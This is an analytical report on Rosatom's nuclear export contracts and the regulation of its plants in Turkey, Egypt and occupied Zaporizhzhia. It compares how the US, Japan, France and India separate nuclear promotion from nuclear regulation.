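A government that wants a nuclear power station usually has to find a designer, a builder, a fuel supplier, a lender and someone to train the staff. Rosatom can provide all of these in one package, under an agreement between the two governments and often with a loan from the Russian state. According to *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, the customer repays the cost of construction and often signs a long contract for Russian fuel or for help with running the plant. Russia also gains a political tie that is likely to last as long as the customer depends on Russia.

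The contract terms vary a good deal. The table below draws mainly on a list of contracts compiled by OSW. Under most of these contracts, Rosatom designs and builds the plant, then hands it over to a local owner.

| Plant | Contract | Estimated cost | Russian money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akkuyu, Turkey (4 reactors) | Build, own and operate | $20–25 billion | All of it at the start |
| El Dabaa, Egypt (4) | Build and hand over | $28–30 billion | Much of the cost |
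| Paks II, Hungary (2) | Build and hand over | Over $13 billion | About 80%, as a loan |
| Rooppur, Bangladesh (2) | Build and hand over | $13.5 billion | A loan of $11.4 billion |
| Kudankulam 3 to 6, India (4) | Build and hand over | $6–10 billion per pair | 85% for units 3 and 4, 50% for units 5 and 6 |
| Bushehr 2 and 3, Iran (2) | Build and hand over | $10 billion | None. Iran pays. |

The package solves two problems for a country with little nuclear experience. One supplier is responsible for the whole plant and can't blame a fault on another firm's design, and the customer doesn't have to persuade private banks to lend billions of dollars. The disadvantage is dependence, because a customer that falls out with its builder also falls out with its lender and fuel supplier.

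### The contract for Akkuyu

Turkey launched tenders for a nuclear plant in 1977, 1982 and 1996 but eventually cancelled all three. When it tried again in 2008, only one group, a Russian one, submitted a bid. The government then gave up on tenders and signed an agreement with Russia in 2010 for a plant at Akkuyu on the Mediterranean coast. Lale and Yazgan, in *Nuclear power developments*, set out the main terms:

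- A project company in Turkey owns the plant. Rosatom began with all the shares, and the Russian side must always keep at least 51%.
- Turkey provides the site free of charge.
- A Turkish state company buys 70% of the electricity from the first two reactors and 30% from the other two. It does so for 15 years at 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour, with no increase for inflation.
- After that, the project company gives the Turkish government 20% of its net profit for the rest of the plant's life.
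- The company pays 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour into a fund for waste and the same into a fund for dismantling the plant.
- If the two governments cannot settle a dispute, it goes to arbitration in The Hague.

Rosatom is responsible for financing Turkey's Akkuyu plant, running it for 60 years and dismantling it, according to Michalski (2025), in *Turkey's nuclear power plant*. A presentation published by the IAEA shows that the Russian side first gave almost 93% of the shares to Rosenergoatom, which runs Russia's own nuclear plants and was to operate Akkuyu, and about 3.5% to the construction contractor, Atomstroyexport. The owner, builder and operator therefore all came from the same group.

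Turkey's guaranteed purchases would bring Rosatom roughly $2.3 billion a year, or $35 billion over 15 years. This assumes that the four 1,200-megawatt reactors run at 90% of capacity and produce about 38 billion kilowatt-hours a year, half of which Turkey has to buy. Michalski puts the cost of construction at $24 to $25 billion. Rosatom also has to pay for fuel, staff and capital out of this income, and because the price is fixed in dollars, inflation reduces its real value with each year of delay.

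These terms affect safety in two opposite ways. Rosatom will have to deal with any bad weld or weak concrete at Akkuyu for 60 years, so it has more reason to build well than a contractor who leaves once the plant is finished. But it earns nothing from the plant until it runs, so it also has a strong reason to start it early.

The project is late, as Turkey and Russia originally planned to start the first reactor in 2023. Michalski blames the delay on financing problems, saying that foreign banks were afraid to deal with Russian ones under US sanctions and that funds meant for the plant were frozen in American banks. Rosatom also had trouble getting turbines, control systems and other parts from Western suppliers. In September 2025, President Erdoğan said the two sides had tested a way around the financing problem, in which the Turkish state company BOTAŞ pays for Russian gas and the money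 stays in Turkey to fund the plant.

Rosatom has also looked for partners, and the 2010 agreement lets it sell up to 49% of the Akkuyu project. Its head, Alexei Likhachev, said in November 2026 that Turkish investors were interested and that the talks were confidential, according to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026). The first reactor was then about to begin hot tests, which heat the equipment to working conditions without nuclear fuel. Likhachev hoped to load fuel in December and deliver electricity in January or February 2027.

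### Who regulates Akkuyu

Turkey, not Rostekhnadzor, licenses the Akkuyu nuclear plant. The 2010 agreement requires the project company to get its permits in Turkey. The nuclear regulator there was at first the Turkish Atomic Energy Authority (TAEK), which the prime minister supervised directly. In 2018 a new law created a separate regulator, NDK, with its own technical support company, NÜTED, according to the European Commission's *Support to the Regulatory Authority of Turkey*. Construction of the first reactor began the same year.

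The regulator lacked experienced people. *NÜTED (Nuclear Technical Support Organization)*, a presentation by the company's director general (Ceylan, 2023), reports that NÜTED had 100 staff in January 2023. More than half of its technical experts had three years or less of nuclear experience, and only 17% had more than ten. NÜTED recruited from the oil and gas industry and hired specialists from countries that already used similar reactors.

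NDK and NÜTED had a great deal to check. The application for a permit to begin commissioning tests on Akkuyu's second reactor ran to more than 22,000 pages, according to World Nuclear News' *Permission granted for commissioning work on Akkuyu 2*. That is about 270 pages for each technical expert NÜTED had in early 2023, although NDK also has its own staff. In 2021 the International Energy Agency urged the Turkish government to give both bodies more support and to ask for outside reviews, according to Dalton's *IEA Calls For More Government Support On Akkuyu Nuclear Station Commissioning* (2021). The IAEA reviewed NDK in September 2022 (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Türkiye*, 2022).

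Turkey took advice from several countries. The trade weekly Technický týdeník reported that TAEK hired a Czech institute, ÚJV Řež, to write a method for licensing the plant, check the investor's safety documents against it and train TAEK's staff to use it. Between 2017 and 2022 the European Union spent about €1.7 million on help from the French institute IRSN and the German institute GRS. The two institutes taught Turkish staff to model accidents in a VVER-1200, the type of reactor at Akkuyu, and sent them to building sites in France and Britain. The institutes also watched NDK carry out ten inspections in Turkey, Russia and Ukraine.

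Russia's regulator also advises NDK, its Turkish counterpart. Rostekhnadzor's *Turkish nuclear regulatory authority observes practical exams at Novovoronezh full-scale simulator* (2025) describes a visit by NDK officials to watch Russian operators take their practical tests. The two regulators have had an agreement on licensing and supervision since June 2010. The cooperation makes technical sense because Rostekhnadzor has already licensed reactors of the same design at Novovoronezh. If NDK relied on Rostekhnadzor alone, it would inherit any weakness in the Russian review, but the Czech, French and German advice makes that less likely.

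A less obvious concern is that NÜTED planned to seek work from Rosatom's other customers, which gave it a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. Ceylan hoped the company would sell its services to either regulators or licence holders in Egypt, Uzbekistan and Hungary, where Rosatom also has projects. In 2023 this was only a plan, and an understandable one, because NÜTED would need work for its specialists once Akkuyu was finished.

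### The complaints about El Dabaa

Rosatom is building four VVER-1200 reactors at El Dabaa, on Egypt's Mediterranean coast, under an agreement that Egypt and Russia signed in November 2015. Russia is financing much of the plant. Bellona reports that Rosatom's companies will also supply fuel for the plant's lifetime, help run it for the first ten years and provide equipment for storing spent fuel. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Egypt*, the agreement also covers the "development of regulatory infrastructure", which means Russia agreed to help develop the system that would check Russian work.

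The customer at El Dabaa is a state body, the Nuclear Power Plants Authority (NPPA). On 17 August 2026 the news outlet Politico published details of a confidential letter that the NPPA had sent to Rosatom on 4 June. According to Bellona's summary, the NPPA described defects in the foundation slabs of the first three reactors, and a faulty cylindrical wall and empty spaces behind metal cladding at the fourth. It accused Rosatom's staff of "deliberate negligence" and of violating nuclear safety culture, the habits and priorities that make people put safety first. Politico also obtained internal Rosatom documents, including a warning that completion of the first reactor could slip from September 2028 to March 2030.

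In November, Frontelligence Insight (2026) published a second account, *Russia's Nuclear Troubles in Egypt*, with more details from its own set of the documents, including a Russian translation of the letter. In this version, the NPPA demanded that Rosatom replace its project director and complained that the company had reported fictitious work, failed to pay local subcontractors and tried to hide injuries. The site had 22,500 workers when the plan called for 33,450. Rosatom put the project 0.86% behind schedule, while the NPPA calculated 11.75%.

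Rosatom's press office replied on the day of Politico's report that the project's contractual, technical and supervisory procedures had not confirmed any of the allegations, according to *Росатом опроверг информацию Politico о претензиях Египта по АЭС* (Mamaev, 2026), an article on a Russian state media site. That is narrower than a denial, because a complaint can be accurate before any procedure has confirmed it. In October, Rosatom blamed coordinated misinformation campaigns and said that construction was on schedule, according to *Russia accuses foreign actors of spreading misinformation to sabotage Egypt's El-Dabaa* (Egypt Independent, 2026).

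The Egyptian authorities also defended the project. The NPPA called Politico's report inaccurate and unbalanced, and said that finding and correcting work that does not meet specifications is routine on a project of this size. Egypt's nuclear regulator, ENRA, said that it was continuously overseeing construction and that the plant met international standards, according to Egyptian Streets' *Egypt's Nuclear Regulator Responds to Safety Concerns Over El Dabaa Plant* (2026).

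Politico got the leaked documents from an unnamed intelligence official, according to Al Manassa's *Egypt disputes leaked claims over Dabaa nuclear safety* (2026), and an intelligence service may well want to damage Russian exports. Frontelligence's copy could come from the same leak, so it is not clearly independent confirmation. Still, the letter is probably genuine, since neither Rosatom nor the NPPA called it a forgery in their published replies, and the NPPA's answer was mostly about how serious the defects were. But the letter comes from a contract dispute, in which a customer has reason to list every grievance in strong terms.

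None of this makes El Dabaa a radiation hazard, because the site has no nuclear fuel yet. Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear expert at Bellona, said he would worry much more if Rosatom left the defects uncorrected or denied them. His colleague Alexander Nikitin thought the unusual thing was that the complaints had become public, which might mean the two sides could not settle them in private.

Late in August, less than two weeks after the quality complaints were reported, Egypt's electricity minister met Likhachev in Russia and discussed buying two more reactors, which would raise the plant's capacity from 4.8 to 7.2 gigawatts. The two governments were also discussing small reactors for industry and remote regions. Egypt may believe that Rosatom will repair the faults. It may also have few good alternatives, since a new supplier would bring a different design and different fuel, and would need to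 find its own financing.

### What a customer's regulator can correct

A customer's regulator has the most influence over faults that its inspectors can see before work continues. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Turkish law requires NDK to certify every factory that supplies equipment for Akkuyu. NDK and NÜTED study the manufacturer's quality plan and inspect the work at agreed stages. Turkish inspectors therefore visit factories in Russia, where they can check components before shipment to Turkey.

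At El Dabaa, Rosatom had to spend a year repairing faulty foundation slabs, according to Frontelligence Insight's account of the letter. If that is accurate, someone found bad concrete under three reactors early enough to fix it. The available accounts do not show whether ENRA ordered the repairs or the NPPA, as the customer, insisted on them.

The difference matters because Egypt has two bodies that can object. ENRA regulates the plant, and the NPPA will own it and wants what it is paying for. At Akkuyu, Rosatom is both the builder and the majority owner, so no Turkish customer is checking the concrete for its own sake or could write a letter like the NPPA's. World Nuclear News reports that 17 experts from the World Association of Nuclear Operators spent more than two weeks at Akkuyu before the start-up. The association is an industry body, however, and NDK is the only outside organisation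 that can stop work there.

The contracts also affect how easily a regulator can refuse a licence. Turkey pays only for the electricity it receives, so if NDK kept a reactor closed, Rosatom would lose most of the money. If ENRA did the same at El Dabaa, Egypt would have a plant that produced nothing and a large debt to Russia. Turkey's contract therefore makes it easier to refuse a licence than Egypt's does, but it also means fewer people check the work.

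A customer country's nuclear regulator can reject a pump or a wall, but it cannot change how Rosatom reports to its customers, stop sanctions from affecting spare parts, or separate the fuel contract from the loan.

### The seizure of Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine has six reactors and is the largest nuclear power station in Europe. Russian troops captured it on 4 March 2022, in the second week of the full-scale invasion. In *Rosatom 2025*, a study for Bellona, Nikitin and Gorchakov (2026) describe this as the first time a state had seized a civilian nuclear site by force. They call Rosatom's part in it "state nuclear terrorism", a view that may affect the rest of their report.

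In the autumn of 2022 Russia declared the Zaporizhzhia region annexed, although it did not control all of it. In October President Putin ordered his government to take the nuclear plant there into federal ownership, and Rosatom set up a new company to operate it. From then on, Russia treated the plant as one of its own, subject to Russian nuclear law and regulated by Rostekhnadzor.

Rostekhnadzor has since issued operating licences for three of the six reactors, according to *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026). All six reactors are shut down, but they still contain fuel that needs constant cooling, and the cooling pumps depend on power lines close to the front. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of shelling the area.

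Rosatom says it is keeping the Zaporizhzhia plant safe and preparing it to restart when the fighting ends. Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that ran the plant before the war, says a restart would be unsafe without a complete inspection and overhaul. Nikitin and Gorchakov report that Ukrainian experts and officials think this work would take two to two and a half years. Ukraine began modernising its reactors' control and safety systems with Westinghouse and European partners in the mid-2000s, and it doubts that Rosatom can maintain these systems properly.

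Energoatom has an obvious interest in saying that only it can run the plant, but one of its objections, about cooling water, does not depend on anyone's opinion of Rosatom. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 deprived the plant of its main source of cooling water, and Rosatom is still looking for replacements, including a floating pumping station. Any regulator would want that problem solved before letting six large reactors run at full power.

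The workforce is another concern. Nikitin and Gorchakov cite an investigation in which the Ukrainian rights group Truth Hounds and Greenpeace Ukraine allege pressure on staff, breaches of safety standards, and crimes against employees and residents of the plant's town. Russia reported that 4,817 people had employment contracts at the plant in June 2025, including 1,012 operating staff. The IAEA had counted about 2,100 people there on working days. Both figures could be right, because not everyone with a contract is on site on the same day.

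### The dispute over who may license the plant

Ukraine maintains that the Zaporizhzhia plant is Ukrainian property and that Russia cannot gain authority over it by occupying it. On this view, Rostekhnadzor's licences have no legal force. In February 2023, Ukraine sanctioned Rostekhnadzor's deputy head, Alexey Ferapontov, for his part in efforts to legitimise the seizure and put the plant under Russian regulation.

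Russia took the opposite position in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the Agency* (2025). Russia called Zaporizhzhia a Russian nuclear facility and Rostekhnadzor its "competent authority". It said it was "absurd" for the IAEA to comment on the plant's lack of contact with the Ukrainian regulator. It also said that the IAEA's experts were at the site by Russian invitation, as "a gesture of our goodwill", and would now travel in and out only through Russian territory.

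In the same note, Russia complains that the IAEA's reports describe the plant as belonging to Ukraine and subject to Ukraine's agreement on nuclear safeguards, and that they quote UN General Assembly resolutions. The agency's experts at the site have also complained that they lack full access. Because Russia controls access to the plant, the IAEA has to negotiate with it about the safety of a plant that the agency regards as Ukrainian.

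Rostekhnadzor's inspections at Zaporizhzhia are easier to defend than its licences. Somebody has to check the cooling and electrical equipment at the six fuelled reactors, and Ukrainian inspectors cannot get in. Russia counted 110 Rostekhnadzor checks by June 2025, with IAEA experts present at 39. That suggests regular activity, although the note does not include what the inspectors found or whether they made Rosatom change anything. Issuing an operating licence goes further, because it treats Russia as the state entitled to decide whether the reactors may run.

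Rostekhnadzor also probably could not have refused the licences. The President had declared the plant Russian, so a refusal would have contradicted state policy during a war. The licences are therefore poor evidence that the reactors are fit to operate.

### The July 2026 talks

On 10 July 2026, Russia and the IAEA met in Kaliningrad for their thirteenth round of consultations on the safety and security of the Zaporizhzhia plant. Likhachev led the Russian delegation, which included Rostekhnadzor's head, Alexander Trembitsky. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, led the agency's side. According to Atommedia, which publishes Rosatom's press releases, the Russian delegation also included officials from the Foreign Ministry, the National Guard and the army's radiation protection troops.

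At the meeting, Likhachev accused Ukraine of attacks that he said had killed seven people and injured 40 since late April, and he asked the IAEA to condemn them publicly. He also reported on repairs to a high-voltage line. Rosatom's release doesn't include anything Trembitsky said, but he may well have spoken, since Rosatom would naturally focus on its own chief.

Rosatom's political rank helps explain why its chief, rather than the regulator's, led the delegation. Nikitin and Gorchakov point out that Sergei Kiriyenko, who led the corporation until 2016, now chairs its supervisory board and is also first deputy chief of staff to the President. No comparable Kremlin figure has a formal role at Rostekhnadzor.

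### Ferapontov's appointment to the IAEA

On 16 November 2026 Grossi wrote to the 35 members of the IAEA's board proposing Ferapontov as deputy director general in charge of the Department of Nuclear Energy, according to the Associated Press' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint Russian official to senior post* (2026). Five days later a Russian diplomat in Vienna said that Grossi had approved the appointment and that Ferapontov would arrive early in 2027. Ferapontov joined the Russian nuclear regulator in 2003 and became deputy head of Rostekhnadzor in 2008. Before that he had been a senior manager at two large insurance companies, Kommersant reported.

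He replaces another Russian, Mikhail Chudakov, who had held senior posts at Rosatom. The IAEA suspended Chudakov in September over derogatory remarks about women and sexual minorities in a book he had published under a pseudonym, not over his links to Rosatom.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called Ferapontov's appointment "categorically unacceptable". On 24 November his ministry and the energy ministry demanded that Grossi reverse it, arguing that it was incompatible with the integrity and independence that the IAEA's statute requires of its staff. An EU spokesman said the EU regretted the appointment and saw Russia's role in international bodies as part of an effort to make Russia's position look normal. Greenpeace had warned Grossi against the appointment a week earlier, pointing out that Ferapontov had officially visited the occupied plant in April 2024.

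Grossi replied that he was "not appointing a policy or rewarding a country". He said international officials must act independently of their governments, that a Russian had held the post before, and that Ferapontov was a well-known expert in nuclear safety and security. These are fair points about international appointments in general, but they do not address Ukraine's objection, which is to what Ferapontov did at Zaporizhzhia, not to his nationality.

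Sybiha also mentioned Grossi's campaign to become UN Secretary-General. Russia can veto candidates for that job, which gives Grossi a possible motive to avoid offending it. This is not evidence of a bargain, however, and Russia has complained for years that Grossi's reports favour Ukraine.

The harm Ferapontov's appointment could do depends partly on the department he will lead. That department helps countries plan and run nuclear power programmes. The IAEA has a separate department for nuclear safety, under Karine Herviou, which runs the missions that review Rostekhnadzor. Ferapontov will therefore not be in charge of judging his former agency, but he will advise governments that are deciding whether to build reactors, and Rosatom will want to sell to many of them.

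## Do other countries' arrangements show that separating promoter and regulator matters?

Russia combines three things that could each weaken nuclear oversight. The state owns the industry, the promoter holds some of the regulator's powers, and courts, parliament and the press can rarely challenge either of them. Russia's case alone can't show which matters most, but four other countries combine them differently. France has a state-owned operator and a separate regulator. Japan had private operators and a regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. India, a democracy with active courts and newspapers, placed its regulator under the promoter. The United States separated promotion from regulation for power stations but not for weapons plants.

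### The American split of 1974

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear power and licensed the companies that used it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, mainly for reasons of energy policy. During the oil crisis of 1973, President Nixon had asked for a single agency to research every source of energy, and the commission's laboratories were its obvious core.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) lists separating regulation from promotion as an additional purpose of the legislation. The committee was responding to growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between the Atomic Energy Commission's two roles. It also wanted closer supervision of a fast-growing industry authorised to hold about a million pounds of plutonium and enriched uranium, roughly half of it weapons-grade.

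The U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), which became law that October, created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC opened in January 1975 with the licensing staff of the old Atomic Energy Commission. The Senate must confirm each of its five commissioners. Congress also declared that both agencies replacing the old commission should have adequate technical resources, so it recognized that a separate regulator could still be too weak to do its job.

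The split did not prevent a serious accident in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found that some of the old agency's promotional attitude survived at the NRC, which is unsurprising because the NRC's staff had come from that agency. The NRC did later use its power to stop work when, in 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

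### Weapons plants that regulated themselves

The 1974 act moved the weapons programme and the naval reactor division to the new energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The department owned the weapons plants, hired contractors to run them, wrote most of their safety rules and inspected them. Power stations, under the same courts and newspapers, had an outside regulator. Comparing the weapons plants with the power stations is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in any of the five countries.

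The best-documented result is at Rocky Flats, near Denver, where the contractor Rockwell made plutonium parts for warheads. The department had long maintained that hazardous-waste law did not apply to its weapons plants. In 1984 a federal court in Tennessee rejected that argument in a case about another plant, which gave environmental officials grounds to enforce the law at weapons plants. In June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The clean-up took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

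Factors other than self-regulation may also have contributed to the damage. The weapons plants were older than most power stations, they worked under Cold War deadlines, and processing plutonium creates more liquid and chemical waste than running a reactor. But the department had its own inspectors at Rocky Flats for years, and a prosecution came only when agencies with no stake in warhead production pursued one. In 1988 Congress created an outside board to review the department's weapons sites. The board can make recommendations but cannot order a plant to close.

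The American weapons plants therefore resemble Rosatom's in that their owner judges most of their safety, but they differ greatly in who else could intervene. A court, a second federal agency and Congress all intervened in the 1980s, while the American programme was still highly secret. No outside body in Russia has brought a comparable case against a weapons plant.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

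The Fukushima Daiichi plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a private company with shareholders. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. After the meltdowns of March 2011, Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission of ten people, including a seismologist, two lawyers and a resident of the affected area. The commission held 900 hours of hearings and visited nuclear plants nine times, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

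*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published by the National Diet of Japan in July 2012, called the accident "manmade". It found that the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce the danger, but gave it no specific instructions to do so. The commission described their relationship as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served the interests of the company it was supposed to control. It blamed the way Japan had organised its nuclear oversight more than the competence of any individual.

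NISA knew of the tsunami risk and did not act on it, so it is a poor defence to say that the tsunami was exceptionally large and that an independent regulator might have underestimated it too. That would be a good defence if NISA had misjudged the risk.

Japan's experience is strong evidence against putting a regulator inside a ministry that promotes nuclear power, even where the state doesn't own the plants. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan had elected politicians, courts and a free press, but none of them forced the regulator, NISA, to act. They made much more difference afterwards, when a commission set up by the Diet questioned senior officials and company executives and published its conclusions within 16 months of the accident. By contrast, the Russian Academy of Sciences' inquiry into the ruthenium cloud of 2017 ended without a final report.

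The commission asked the Diet to monitor the regulator, and said a new one would need above all to be independent of the operators, politicians and the rest of the government. The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in September 2012. It sits under the environment ministry but makes its own decisions. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent, and the law restricts the return of its staff to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2013 it adopted stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and power failures, which existing reactors also had to meet before restarting. The following year it absorbed the institute that had given NISA technical advice.

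In November 2024 the authority formally refused a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the second reactor building at Tsuruga. This refusal is much better evidence of independence than any rule about appointments. However, the reorganisation may not fully explain it. The same officials might have been just as strict inside the old ministry after an accident that forced more than 100,000 people from their homes.

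There are also signs that the separation is weakening. In 2023 Japan's Diet took the rules on reactors' operating lifetimes out of the nuclear safety law and let the economy ministry decide on extensions. The nuclear regulator still checks the safety of ageing reactors, and it accepted the change by four votes to one. The dissenting commissioner, a geologist, said that no new scientific findings had called for it.

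### France's state-owned operator

Électricité de France (EDF) runs all of France's nuclear power stations, and the state has owned the whole company since 2023. The government wants EDF to build new reactors and keep the old ones running. France is therefore a good test of whether state ownership by itself makes strict regulation impossible.

The French parliament created the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) by law in June 2006 as an independent administrative authority, so ministers cannot give it instructions. In September 2017 ASN ordered EDF to shut down all four reactors at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, after EDF reported that part of a canal embankment might fail in a severe earthquake and flood the site. ASN allowed the reactors to restart only after EDF had strengthened the embankment, about two months later. At full power the four reactors produce almost 90 million kilowatt-hours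 a day, so the shutdown was expensive for EDF, which the state mostly owned. Gosatomnadzor never managed anything similar at a Russian power station, and Rostekhnadzor is not known to have done so.

ASN had relied for much of its technical advice on IRSN, a separate public institute that published its opinions, so anyone could see when the regulator departed from its experts' advice. On 1 January 2025 the government merged the two into the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection, as ASNR (2025) announced. According to ASNR's *ASN Annual report 2024*, the title of the 2024 law behind the merger refers to the challenges of the nuclear industry's "renewal". Critics could reasonably see the merger as reshaping the regulator to suit the building programme. Parts of IRSN went to the armed forces ministry and to the French atomic energy commission, a research body that develops nuclear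 technology.

The case for the merger is sensible. A regulator with its own experts does better on the third test than one that has to request them from another body, and Japan made the same choice in 2014. The merger is also quite different from Russia's in 2004, which gave the nuclear regulator mines and pipelines to oversee as well. The risk is that disagreements between experts and decision-makers will now take place inside one organisation, where the public may not hear about them.

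The French government had difficulty getting the change through parliament. Deputies rejected a first attempt in March 2023. A year later, a committee of the Assemblée nationale deleted the article creating the new authority from the bill, but the full house then approved the merger. Putin's edict of May 2004 did not go through comparable parliamentary scrutiny.

France separates promoter and regulator only for civilian sites, which ASNR regulates. A different authority, which answers to the ministers for defence and industry, oversees military sites.

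### India's regulator under the promoter

India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) most closely resembles the arrangement that Minatom's allies wanted in Russia in 2000. A committee recommended in February 1981 that the board have its own legal basis. The government instead set it up by executive order in 1983, using a clause that let it delegate powers to subordinates.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General examined the country's nuclear regulator in *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012). The board's chairman reported to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who also headed the Department of Atomic Energy. That department promotes nuclear power and controls the company that runs the reactors, so the board answered to the person in charge of what it regulated. The department also handled the board's budget and wrote the safety rules. The board could not impose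 fines, and the maximum fine for breaking the rules was 500 rupees, or about $10. The government could remove the board's chairman before his three-year term ended.

The auditor listed other countries that had given their regulators a basis in law, including Pakistan in 2001. It concluded that the Indian board was on "very tenuous ground" as an independent regulator.

The department replied in February 2012 that reform was under way. It had introduced a bill for a new regulator the previous September, and it blamed earlier delays on "unforeseen developments". It also pointed out that the board's chairman had the financial powers of a head of department and that the board always took part in drafting safety rules. The auditor was not persuaded, because more than 30 years had passed since the first recommendation. The bill lapsed in 2014 when parliament dissolved for an election.

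Others questioned the audit itself. *CAG Appraisal of AERB* (2012), from the Indian defence think tank CAPS, objected to judging a regulator by "counting and accounting". Parthasarathy (2012), in *CAGs Proliferation of Nuclear Errors*, argued that the auditors lacked technical expertise. As the board's former secretary, he knew its work well and had a stake in its reputation. But he agreed that poor control of medical X-ray units and a failure to inspect some hazardous radiation sources needed urgent correction. Neither objection addresses the board's reporting line, which can be understood without technical knowledge.

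India has had no severe reactor accident but, as in Russia, this is only weak evidence of safety. The most serious event at a power station was a turbine fire at Narora in March 1993, which cut off the reactor's normal power supply for about 17 hours. Operators kept the core cool, and there was no significant release of radiation. The best-known fatal accident happened outside the power industry, in April 2010, when a worker at a scrapyard in Mayapuri, Delhi, died after a university wrongly disposed of a radiation source.

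In 1995 India's nuclear regulatory board compiled a list of about 130 safety problems at the atomic energy department's sites, and the government kept it secret. Campaigners sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the secrecy in 2004. In 2000 the department removed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which does weapons work, from the board's oversight. Russia's government ended Gosatomnadzor's control over military-related work the same year. India's free press, independent courts and blunt national auditor could expose the regulator's weakness, but for decades they were unable to correct it.

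India's parliament finally gave the board a legal basis in December 2025 with the SHANTI Act. *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework* (Oak and Budhwar, 2026) argues that the act changes the board's position fundamentally. The board will be able to suspend or cancel licences, impose penalties, and search premises. Companies can ask an expert council to review its decisions, then appeal to a tribunal and finally to the Supreme Court. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary*, the government still appoints the board's members on the advice of a selection committee. A critic interviewed in Deccan Herald's *SHANTI Bill new nuke law shields suppliers from disaster liability* would have preferred a separate law to protect the regulator. The act covers many subjects besides the regulator, and mainly opens the industry to private companies.

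The act could not come into force until a further notice set a starting date, although Oak and Budhwar write that it did so when the President signed it. In August 2026 the law firm Fox Mandal reported that its provisions were still not in force. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* reports that the draft rules went out for public comment that month. The Department of Atomic Energy, the promoter, issued them, so it was still taking the lead on the rules, as it had when the auditor complained in 2012.

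### A separate regulator under pressure

The NRC has been formally separate from the promotion of nuclear power for more than fifty years. President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), brings back some of the promotional role. When considering a licence, the NRC must now weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety. It has 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an old one may keep operating. The order also requires staff cuts, although the teams that license new reactors may grow, and it reduces the NRC's committee of outside safety experts to the legal minimum. The NRC must rewrite its regulations with help from the White House budget office and the administration's cost-cutting team.

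Clark (2026), in *How Trump's Nuclear EO Has Transformed The NRC*, calls President Trump's executive order on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the most sweeping reform of the agency in a generation. About three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. Hanson said Trump had given no cause.

The administration had a case for faster licensing. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Of those the NRC has authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so it collects more money when a review takes longer. In 2024 Congress had told the agency not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Slow licensing is only part of the explanation, because electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1970s and several projects ran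 far over budget. Still, an elected government is entitled to decide how much risk the country should accept in return for more electricity, and a deadline does not oblige a regulator to approve an application.

Independence matters most in individual decisions, such as whether a particular reactor's cooling system is safe enough. The order does not dictate those decisions, but a commissioner who has seen a colleague dismissed without explanation has a reason to consider the President's reaction before refusing a licence. That pressure exists even though the NRC has not been merged with a promoter of nuclear power. Gosatomnadzor depended on a president in much the same way in the 1990s.

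In the United States, companies and campaigners can still challenge the new regulations in court, and Congress can change the NRC's budget and duties. In Russia, a regulator that loses the President's support has no comparable institutions to appeal to.

### Five countries on the five tests

The ratings in this table are judgements. Japan appears twice because its arrangements changed so much after Fukushima. Russia's ratings are for 2026.

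| Country | Separate from the promoter? | Able to stop work? | Own money and experts? | Able to enter every site? | Able to publish its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | Yes, but the President has told it to weigh the benefits of nuclear power | Yes, as at Peach Bottom | Mostly. It has its own specialists but has to cut staff. | No. The Energy Department oversees most weapons work. | Yes |
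| Japan, 2010 | No | Partly. It did not act on the known tsunami risk. | Partly | Yes. Japan has no weapons sites. | Partly |
| Japan, 2026 | Yes | Yes, as at Tsuruga | Yes | Yes | Yes. It broadcasts its main meetings. |
| France, 2026 | Yes | Yes, as at Tricastin | Yes | No. A separate authority covers defence. | Yes, though its experts no longer have their own institute |
| India, August 2026 | No. The new act was not yet in force. | Partly. It could withhold permits but not impose fines. | No. The department handled its budget. | No | Weakly |
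| Russia, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

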